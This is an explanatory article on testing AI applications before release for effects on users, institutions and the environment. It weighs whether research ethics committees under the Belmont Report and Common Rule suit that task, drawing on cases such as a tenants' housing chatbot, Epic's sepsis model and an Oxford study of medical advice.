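# Testing AI applications for social and environmental impacts before release, and whether research ethics review suits the task

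## What is tested before release, and what research ethics review is

An *AI application* is an AI model together with the interface, instructions, users and setting in which it does a particular job. A *pre-deployment test* is a planned examination of the application before its general release. Many such tests examine only the model's answers. Others check for effects on the environment, such as the electricity and water the application uses, or for a *social impact*, which is a change the application causes in people's wellbeing, beliefs, skills, opportunities, relationships or institutions. Some of these tests need people to take part, and someone must decide whether the test treats them fairly. In medicine, that decision belongs to a *research ethics committee* (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB), an independent group that must approve research on people before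 it starts. Governments, universities and scholars have begun to adapt this arrangement to AI.

### A chatbot for tenants

A trial in the London borough of Southwark tests Housing Helper, a chatbot for people at risk of losing their homes. The chatbot can assess a tenant's situation, give advice in more than 100 languages and draft a letter to the landlord or the council. According to the Centre for Homelessness Impact's *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*, the borough identifies residents who could benefit, and half of them, chosen at random, are offered the chatbot while the rest get the usual services. Recruitment was about to start in February 2026, and the organisers expect final results in spring 2027.

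A housing lawyer could test whether a chatbot like Housing Helper gives right answers by writing two hundred questions and marking its replies, without involving any tenants. That test would not show how using the chatbot affects tenants, the office that handles their claims or the power bill. The Centre for Homelessness Impact will judge Housing Helper by whether it reduces "homelessness duties owed", the legal obligations that a council takes on towards people who have lost a home or are about to. A chatbot with flawless answers could leave that number unchanged because tenants never opened it or the council had nothing to offer them. The number could also fall because some tenants mistakenly concluded that they had no claim and never applied, so even a well-chosen measure of impact like this one needs to be used alongside others.

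New York City's chatbot for business owners failed the simpler kind of test. In 2024, reporters from two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, asked it questions and got confident, wrong answers. It suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and it got the minimum wage wrong. Spending an afternoon asking it a list of questions before release would probably have caught both errors. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and by January 2026 the new mayor planned to shut it down.

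The British government tested its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, much more thoroughly. In two public pilots over 18 months, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. The team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and user trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Those measures cover the answers well, and also how users judged them, but they don't include whether people who asked about a benefit went on to receive it.

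### Three levels of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a three-level scheme around this difference in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They drew on safety engineering, where engineers had learned that checking each component of a complex system separately does not show that the whole system is safe. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label data for AI, restates it level by level.

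Tests of *capability* examine the model's outputs and its technical parts, such as the training data. Tests of *human interaction* examine who uses the application and for what, how well it serves different groups, and whether people come to rely on it too much. Tests of *systemic impact* examine the institutions, the economy and the natural environment around it. Misinformation, for example, can be studied at all three levels. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements. Testers need human participants to find out whether anyone believes those statements, because that depends on the reader and on how clearly the application marks its content as synthetic. An experiment on individual readers will not show whether public trust in the media suffers, because that depends on norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers.

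For the tenants' chatbot, testing capability means measuring the share of correct answers. Testing interaction means checking whether a worried tenant understands an answer and acts sensibly on it. Systemic testing examines whether the office's queue grows as machine-drafted letters arrive, and whether tenants who never used the chatbot wait longer as a result. Weidinger and colleagues treat the energy a model uses in answering as an early indicator of environmental harm, which testers can measure at the capability level, while harm to a particular place, such as to the water sources that cool a data centre, is a systemic matter.

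The three levels have no sharp boundaries, and testers can work on all of them at once, but in practice they mostly did not. The authors collected every evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and found that tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. They attributed this partly to the large developers, whose model announcements had mainly reported capability tests.

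### From a written forecast to real use

Several stages lie between a list of test questions and general release. The team behind a tenants' chatbot might begin with an *impact assessment*, a structured written prediction of the application's effects, often made without an experiment. It might then do a *silent run*, in which the chatbot works on live cases and the team records its outputs, but staff advise tenants as usual and nobody acts on those outputs. In a *field test*, the team observes people using the chatbot in a realistic setting under partly controlled conditions, such as in a library with a housing adviser in the room. A *supervised trial* is limited real use, with real consequences, under conditions that an authority or institution sets. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator lets a developer try out a product under supervision before the normal rules apply in full. A trial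 may also have a *stopping rule*, a condition fixed in advance that ends or suspends it, such as a certain number of tenants missing a deadline because they followed the chatbot's advice.

*Human participants* are the people whose behaviour, data or treatment the team studies. They can give *informed consent*, which means freely agreeing to take part after hearing what the test involves and what its risks are. An *affected third party* is someone the tested application affects although they neither use it nor take part in the test, and they have no opportunity to consent. For example, if a landlord in a test refused a voucher holder because of a chatbot's answer, the voucher holder would be an affected third party.

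So a test can do harm before there is any release at all. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, point to Tesla, which drew wide criticism for crashes while it tested autonomous driving on public roads in California. They put the choice of a test into a formula. Out of the possible tests, a team should pick the test *a* with the highest value of

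E[IG(a)] − Σⱼ wⱼ E[EHⱼ(a)] − E[cost(a)]

IG is the information the test yields. EHⱼ is the harm it does to one ethical value, such as privacy or fairness, and wⱼ is the weight the team gives that value. E marks an expected value, since the team has to forecast all of these before it starts. The formula is meant to show teams where they are making judgements, not to give an answer that anyone can simply calculate. The most obvious judgement is how to set the weights, and a developer in a hurry to launch has a reason to set them low. Using averages also involves judgement because, as Gupta and colleagues observe, two tests with the same expected harm can distribute it very differently among groups. Research ethics review takes this weighing away from the people who want to run the test.

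### Where the committees came from

The modern rules on consent are older than the rules on review committees. *The Nuremberg Code* dates from 1947 and came out of the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first point calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and makes whoever starts, directs or carries out the experiment personally responsible for ensuring it. Under later points, the subject may end the experiment, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop it if injury, disability or death looks likely. None of the ten points mentions a committee. The World Medical Association issued its own principles, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. The 1975 revision introduced independent review committees, according to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*.

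In the United States a scandal forced the matter. In 1932 the Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute, began to follow 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. The researchers did not collect informed consent. They told the men that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood", and when penicillin became the treatment of choice they did not offer it. As CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* sets out, the study ended only in 1972, after an Associated Press story and an advisory panel's finding that it was "ethically unjustified". (CDC is the federal public health agency.)

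The National Research Act of 1974 then created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. In its Belmont Report of April 1979, the commission named three principles and attached a practical requirement to each. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

*Respect for persons* means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. It requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should tell volunteers enough to decide whether to take part. Volunteers may want to know more than patients would, because they do not need the procedure. Researchers must also check that people have understood, and avoid undue influence. One of the commission's examples of undue influence is threatening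 to withdraw health services to which a person is entitled. A benefits office that invites its own claimants to try a chatbot comes close to this even if it makes no threat, because claimants may worry that refusing will affect their benefits.

*Beneficence* is an obligation to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. In practice it calls for a systematic assessment of risks and benefits, including psychological, legal, social and economic ones, and for asking whether the study needs human subjects at all. *Justice* concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, and requires a fair selection of subjects. Researchers should not choose welfare patients, minorities or people in institutions because they are easy to reach or in no position to object. The commission gave the example of Tuskegee, where poor rural Black men bore the burdens of research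 into a disease that many other people also had.

The commission also separated research, which aims at generalisable knowledge, from practice, which aims to help a particular patient or client. It said that trying something new is not in itself research, but that an activity with any element of research should undergo review. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because the problems it raised might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and left the subject to a successor. Many tests of AI applications now fall roughly within the gap this left. Putting a chatbot between tenants and a benefits office, for example, looks a good deal like social experimentation.

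American research ethics committees work under the Common Rule, a uniform set of regulations that HHS and 15 other agencies adopted in 1991 and the government revised in 2017. AmeriCorps (2022), the federal agency for volunteering and national service, explained this history when it proposed to adopt the revised text.

### One review, step by step

Suppose an American university wants to run a trial like Southwark's with a federal grant. The grant matters because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information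 the investigator uses. Assigning tenants at random to a chatbot and following their cases would meet both definitions.

The researchers submit a consent form and a protocol that sets out the objective and procedures. Under HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the form has to open with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. It then covers the purpose, the length of participation, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, any alternatives, confidentiality and whom to contact. It must also tell tenants that they can refuse or leave without losing any benefit they are entitled to.

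The next step is to decide how much review the study needs. Some research is *exempt*, including anonymous surveys and brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to them, such as playing an online game. Another exemption covers projects that a federal agency conducts or supports to study public benefit or service programmes, including the procedures for obtaining benefits. The tenants' trial could arguably qualify. If it did, the agency would have to put it on a public list before it began, and the trial would not need the full review.

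If no exemption applies, the study may still qualify for *expedited* review. To qualify, it must fall into a category on a list that HHS publishes and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The chair or an experienced member can review the study without a meeting, and may approve it but not reject it. A trial in which bad advice could lead someone to lose their home seems to carry more than minimal risk, although a researcher might argue that people in housing trouble already get bad advice in daily life.

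Everything else goes to full review at a meeting. The board must have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in the project may not take part in its review. The board can invite specialists, for example in machine learning, but they cannot vote. A majority of the members must attend, including a non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present.

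To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It also checks the selection of subjects, consent, privacy and, where appropriate, the plan for monitoring data for safety. If subjects are vulnerable to pressure, as economically disadvantaged tenants may be, the study must include additional safeguards. The rule gives no formula for weighing risks against benefits. In the tenants' trial, a board might weigh the chance of a missed deadline or a leaked case file against quicker help for those who get the chatbot and evidence that other cities could use. It should leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that evidence, such as effects on public policy.

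The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. The university's officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot approve one it has refused.

The board stays involved after approval. It normally reviews a study again at least once a year if the study went to full review, and it can suspend or terminate approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. Researchers must also get the board's agreement before they change the study, except to remove an immediate hazard. This is manageable for a drug trial, but a chatbot's developer may want to replace the underlying model several times a year, and each replacement could count as a change to the study.

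The tenants' chatbot and applications like it raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can find out before release how such an application will affect its users, other people, the institutions around it and the environment. The second is whether a committee of this kind, designed to protect research subjects from researchers, is the right body to approve and supervise the tests.

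## Tests without participants, and when people are needed

A team can learn a good deal about an AI application before recruiting participants by asking it test questions, running it on old records, running it silently on live cases, or having it talk to simulated people. These methods cost little and put few people at risk. The Belmont principle of beneficence is another reason to try them first, since under it researchers should consider whether a study needs human subjects at all. However, these methods are much weaker at showing how people will respond to the application.

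### Benchmark questions

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Testers put the questions to a model and score its replies against the answer key, usually as the share that are correct. MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, uses questions from licensing exams. If the replies are free text, experts or a second AI model can grade them against written criteria.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a good benchmark score can mislead. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, and exam questions are tidier than the ones people really ask. The authors, most of whom work at Google, call benchmarks a necessary starting point but say they cannot establish how a model performs in real use.

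The format of a test also affects its result. OpenAI launched its consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, and researchers soon gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. A second team tried similar cases on general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one version, the team dropped the test instructions and the multiple-choice format and wrote the messages as a patient might. The team concluded in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that the measured failures depended partly on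 the format. A figure like 52% therefore applies to one way of asking and may not hold for the many other ways users will ask.

Newer models do well on such questions but still make errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers. All three understated some emergencies, and the researchers say their results do not show that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

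### Replay on past records

In a replay, the team runs the application on old cases and compares its outputs with the records. This suits tools that make predictions, but a case in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a World Health Organization (WHO) report, shows that the method can go badly wrong.

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, which built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic trained and tested the model on its own patient records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

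Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 of the patients who most needed an alert, those with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

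Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model could score well by detecting cases that staff had already recognised. Singh did not fault Epic's analysis of its data, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals and patients. According to WHO, Epic contested the independent findings.

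The Michigan researchers also worked from past records, so replay itself was not the problem. They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use, and they left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Readers of a replay result need to know who defined the outcome and over what period the scores were counted.

Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it during 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. False alarms remained common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in one health system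 and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or received far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

The scoring method can make even the better model look more accurate than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the revised version in two ways on the same records. The AUC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, which is the usual method, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

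A replay also cannot show what a doctor would have done with an alert that never appeared. For a chatbot, this problem begins at the second message. If a tenants' chatbot gives different advice from the human adviser in the record, the tenant's recorded reply no longer fits the conversation.

### Silent runs

In a silent run, the application processes live cases but nobody acts on its outputs, and the team later compares them with what happened. Live cases include untidy data that a prepared test set may leave out.

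*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running AI on medical images, which six hospitals have installed. Each model must pass a silent run before clinicians see its results, and the system logs every input, output, time and model version. At the Montreal Heart Institute, models that had passed the silent run still had problems with live data. In about six weeks, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the patient's file lacked the kind of image the model needed. A benchmark containing only suitable images would not have revealed this problem.

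Hiding a model's outputs from staff also prevents them from changing the outcomes used to judge the model. If doctors act on a sepsis alert and give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct alert will look like a false one in the record. Hospitals can also use this method to compare versions. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the old sepsis model kept scoring patients in the background after the new one took over. The comparison was imperfect because staff could see the new model's alerts and may have acted on them.

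It can be hard to keep a silent run from influencing decisions. WHO describes a plan to test, in clinical settings, a tool that identifies bacteria and fungi in microscope images, without basing any decisions on its results. The research ethics committee asked how the team would make sure that nobody acted on them. A silent run may also need a committee's approval, even though nobody has signed up for it, because it uses real people's records. The review boards of all four health systems approved the study by Wong and colleagues and waived informed consent because the risk was minimal.

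The main limitation of a silent run is that it records what the application produces but not how people react. A chatbot for tenants can draft a first reply to every enquiry during a silent run, but the tenants never read these replies, so testers can't learn whether tenants would misunderstand them, ignore them or write back.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much difference people's reactions can make. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The study used ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors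 listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and asked them to imagine themselves in these situations, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

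The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Finally, it repeated the experiment with simulated users, telling one language model to play the patient and ask another for help.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

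People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show that users didn't get the full benefit of the models' knowledge, because they often left out details and then failed to pick out the good suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below what the models managed alone. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one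 was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A benchmark would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in that scenario.

The study's participants were paid £2.25 to act out a script. Real patients could do better because they know their own symptoms better, or worse because they may be frightened. The study also used older models that are far less capable than current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit.

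*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the closest large study since then, bears on half of that question. It tested a conversational agent built on Google's Gemini with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned these users to five versions of the agent. In one, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The researchers judged accuracy using cases in which participants had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider.

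This supports the Oxford explanation and suggests that better design can recover some of what users leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly argues that most tests begin after someone has put the problem into words. Doctors do much of that work when they take a patient's history. The paper cites a classic study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

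But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's diagnoses without testing whether people understood them or acted sensibly on them. At this stage, the Oxford participants lost much of what the models had told them, and a more talkative agent does not help a patient who then picks the wrong item from the list.

### Simulated users

Simulated users are attractive because they are cheap, don't get tired and can't be harmed. The tester gives a language model a goal and a description of a person to play, and gets back a conversation with the application and often a rating of it. But these conversations and ratings may not match those of real people.

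In the Oxford study, simulated patients did better than people on average. A tester could correct for a steady gap, but this one varied because the simulation barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. If human scores had risen ten points for every ten-point rise in simulated scores, the line relating them would have had a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, depending on the model, and close to zero or slightly negative for naming a relevant condition. The simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models alone did, but named a relevant condition far less often.

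*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, in customer service. It uses τ-bench, an established test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline passengers and shoppers, who are normally played by another model. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and the researchers compared them with 31 simulators. An index from 0 to 100 averages six kinds of similarity: style, how users share information, how they seek clarification, how they react to mistakes, how often the task succeeds and how users rate the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Four models specially trained to imitate people scored 67.2 at most.

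The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of research on simulation, also reports that assistants perform substantially worse with more realistic simulated users.

The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They measured how far simulated users were from real ones with a *calibration error*,

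ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that difficulty. The simulation error was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American English, completing 39.4% of their tasks compared with 50.6% for speakers of standard English. A team that tested only with simulated users would have missed much of this. Each combination of age and dialect or country had only about 40 people, so the finer breakdowns are uncertain.

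Simply lowering these scores would not correct them. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated users never succeeded, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time. The choice of simulator also affected the scores. Replacing one version of Anthropic's Sonnet model with another as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

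Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations, where the same gap appears. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a role-playing model improved when evaluated with that model, but real people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, about the same as chance.

Researchers are trying to find out in advance which simulators to trust, but their checks can also miss faults. In an experiment described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user rate one agent too favourably. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the four existing sets of checks detected the bias.

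### Simulated populations

To study effects on groups, a team can create hundreds or thousands of AI agents, each given a description of a different person, and have them answer questions or interact. The team can then see how the answers vary or what the agents do over time, such as how many simulated tenants write to the council in a month.

The strongest evidence for such agents comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. For example, if someone repeated 80 out of 100 answers, the agent would get about 68 right. The agents also had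 smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than agents built from demographic descriptions alone.

That result is impressive, but the team had to recruit more than a thousand people to achieve it. An agent that reproduces someone's opinions may still not react as that person would to bad advice about an eviction, or to three months of using a chatbot.

Cheaper agents, which start from a short description, are more likely to misrepresent minorities. WHO warns of a similar problem with synthetic health data, which an AI model generates to resemble real records. Such data can oversimplify communities and contain false links between characteristics such as age, race and gender.

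Rare reactions are even harder to find through simulation. In the Oxford study, simulated patients chose a course of action ten times for each pairing of a model and a scenario. In 26 of the 30 pairings, all ten choices were right or all ten were wrong. Real participants' choices varied much more. Suppose one tenant in 500 would take a chatbot's advice as a reason to stop paying rent. If every simulated tenant gives the typical response, the team will not find this reaction even by simulating 50,000 tenants.

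### When a test needs participants

These findings support a practical rule. It is a synthesis of several studies, and none of them states it in this form. A test needs human participants if at least one of the following is true:

- The harm depends on how a person responds. A wrong answer about an eviction deadline hurts a tenant who believes it, and a correct one does no good to a tenant who cannot follow it.
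- The harm builds up over time, as when people gradually stop checking an application's answers. A test of single replies cannot show this.
- Nobody has shown that simulation predicts the outcome in question for the people who will use the application. A simulator that imitates shoppers well may still be useless for frightened tenants.
- The developer wants to make a claim about people, for example that the chatbot helps tenants keep their homes.

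WHO takes a simpler and probably stricter position on health. It says that tools meant for direct use on people, or to influence their behaviour, will require research with human participants. In a University of Oxford statement, Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, compared such testing to clinical trials of medicines.

The third condition can stop applying. If a team shows that simulated tenants predict what real tenants do with one version of its chatbot, it could reasonably use the simulations to screen small updates, with occasional checks against people. The other three are harder to avoid, although good enough simulation might one day weaken the first two.

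A council testing a program that sorts its incoming letters by department can replay last year's letters, count the mistakes, and then run the program for a month without acting on its output. It needs no participants if it claims only that the program sends 98% of letters to the right place. To argue that the remaining 2% are harmless because clerks will catch them, the council also needs to watch some clerks at work, since people tend to check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

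A sepsis alarm needs both kinds of test. Replay and a silent run can show how many cases it catches and how many false alerts it raises, and a hospital should stop there if the results are as poor as those of Epic's first model. Even good results would not show that patients get treatment sooner, because that depends on whether nurses and doctors act on the alerts and keep doing so after months of false ones. Testing that would involve both staff and patients as participants.

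A companion chatbot for lonely people meets all four conditions. Researchers can use benchmark questions to check whether it responds safely to a message about suicide, and simulated users to help find obvious failures in long conversations. Neither method can show whether people who talk to it every evening see their friends more or less often after six months. To find that out, researchers need a randomised experiment that compares people who use it for six months with a similar group who do not.

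## Experiments with human participants

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the application. Suppose a survey shows that people who use a companion chatbot are lonelier than people who don't. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they later differ by more than can be explained by chance, the difference is an effect of being given the chatbot.

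Researchers who test advanced AI often call this kind of experiment a *human uplift study*, where uplift is the improvement in people's performance from access to AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that, despite the name, some of these studies find no improvement. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) They interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, on subjects from biological weapons to education.

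Common standards are only now appearing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines that borrow from medicine, psychology and economics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for public comment on 24 November 2026.

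### Choosing the comparison

The measured effect of an application depends on what the comparison group gets. In an invented example, 40% of tenants with an eviction notice take the right next step unaided, 50% do so with a search engine, 55% with a chatbot and 75% with a housing adviser. The chatbot's result is then 15 percentage points better than no help, 5 points better than a search engine and 20 points worse than an adviser. A council that now offers no help could reasonably compare the chatbot with no help, but a council that plans to replace its advisers has to compare the chatbot with them.

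In the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, some control groups had only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others had help from human experts. A true "no tool" group is hard to arrange. One interviewee observed that programmers already had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot always measures its advantage over an existing tool. Search engines now often put an AI-written answer at the top of the page, so control groups that use search may also get help from AI.

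Control participants can also cheat. Researchers running a drug trial can withhold the drug, but someone in the control group of a chatbot trial can open a rival chatbot on their phone. This will usually make the tested chatbot look less effective than it is. The interviewees' remedies included lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring what they used, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people would admit to breaking the rules. Participants may also pass on what they learned from the chatbot to friends in the control group. To limit this, researchers sometimes randomise whole classes or communities instead of individuals.

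Researchers cannot easily hide from participants whether they are using a chatbot, whereas in a drug trial they can give the comparison group a dummy pill. Participants who expect the chatbot to help may try harder or rate their own work more highly. Researchers can at least hide each participant's group from the people who mark the results.

### Outcome, duration and analysis

A trial should measure the outcome that people care about, although this is often slow or expensive. Kelly and colleagues warn against measures that AI can improve without making anyone more capable, such as speed, or marks that reward fluent writing. For example, a chatbot may help a tenant write a longer, more polished letter to the council that still leaves out the one fact the council needs. Researchers who scored the letters would find a benefit that they might not find if they followed the tenants' cases.

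Some effects take months to appear, but a longer trial is harder to control. Participants drop out, and they have more time to share advice or try other tools. The application may also change. An interviewee planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An update that reaches only some participants may leave the groups no longer comparable. If everyone gets it at once, the trial can still give a valid result, but for a changing product rather than any single version. Kelly and colleagues recommend keeping the same model version throughout the study, which often requires the developer's cooperation.

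Before collecting data, researchers can *register* the trial, which means publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome, the number of participants and the method of analysis. Otherwise they can measure many outcomes and report whichever looks best. If an application has no effect and a team tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kelly and colleagues also propose that an independent party check that the plan was complete before data collection began and that the team's code reproduces its results.

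AI researchers need to report ethics review and consent more often. For *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to analyze the papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers had collected data from people. Of these, 26% reported an independent ethics review and 18% reported consent. Studies that didn't report review or consent may still have had them.

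In the main analysis, researchers normally compare everyone who was offered the application, including people who never opened it, with everyone who was not. In Southwark's trial of Housing Helper, for example, comparing only the residents who used the chatbot with the control group would undo the randomisation, because tenants who take up the offer may be more organised or more desperate than the others. However, including non-users dilutes the result. If a chatbot improves a score by 10 points among the people who use it, and 40% of those offered it do so, the average improvement across everyone offered it is 4 points.

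### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few participants can miss an effect that is really there. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ²/δ²

δ is the smallest difference between the groups' averages that the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the risk of error the researchers accept. z_α/2 is 1.96 if they accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. z_β is 0.84 if they want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

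If the chatbot has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call small, about 58% of the chatbot group would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if it had no effect. The z values add up to 2.80. Squaring that gives 7.84, doubling gives 15.68, and dividing by 0.2² (0.04) gives 392 people per group, or 784 in all. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the team should recruit 490 per group.

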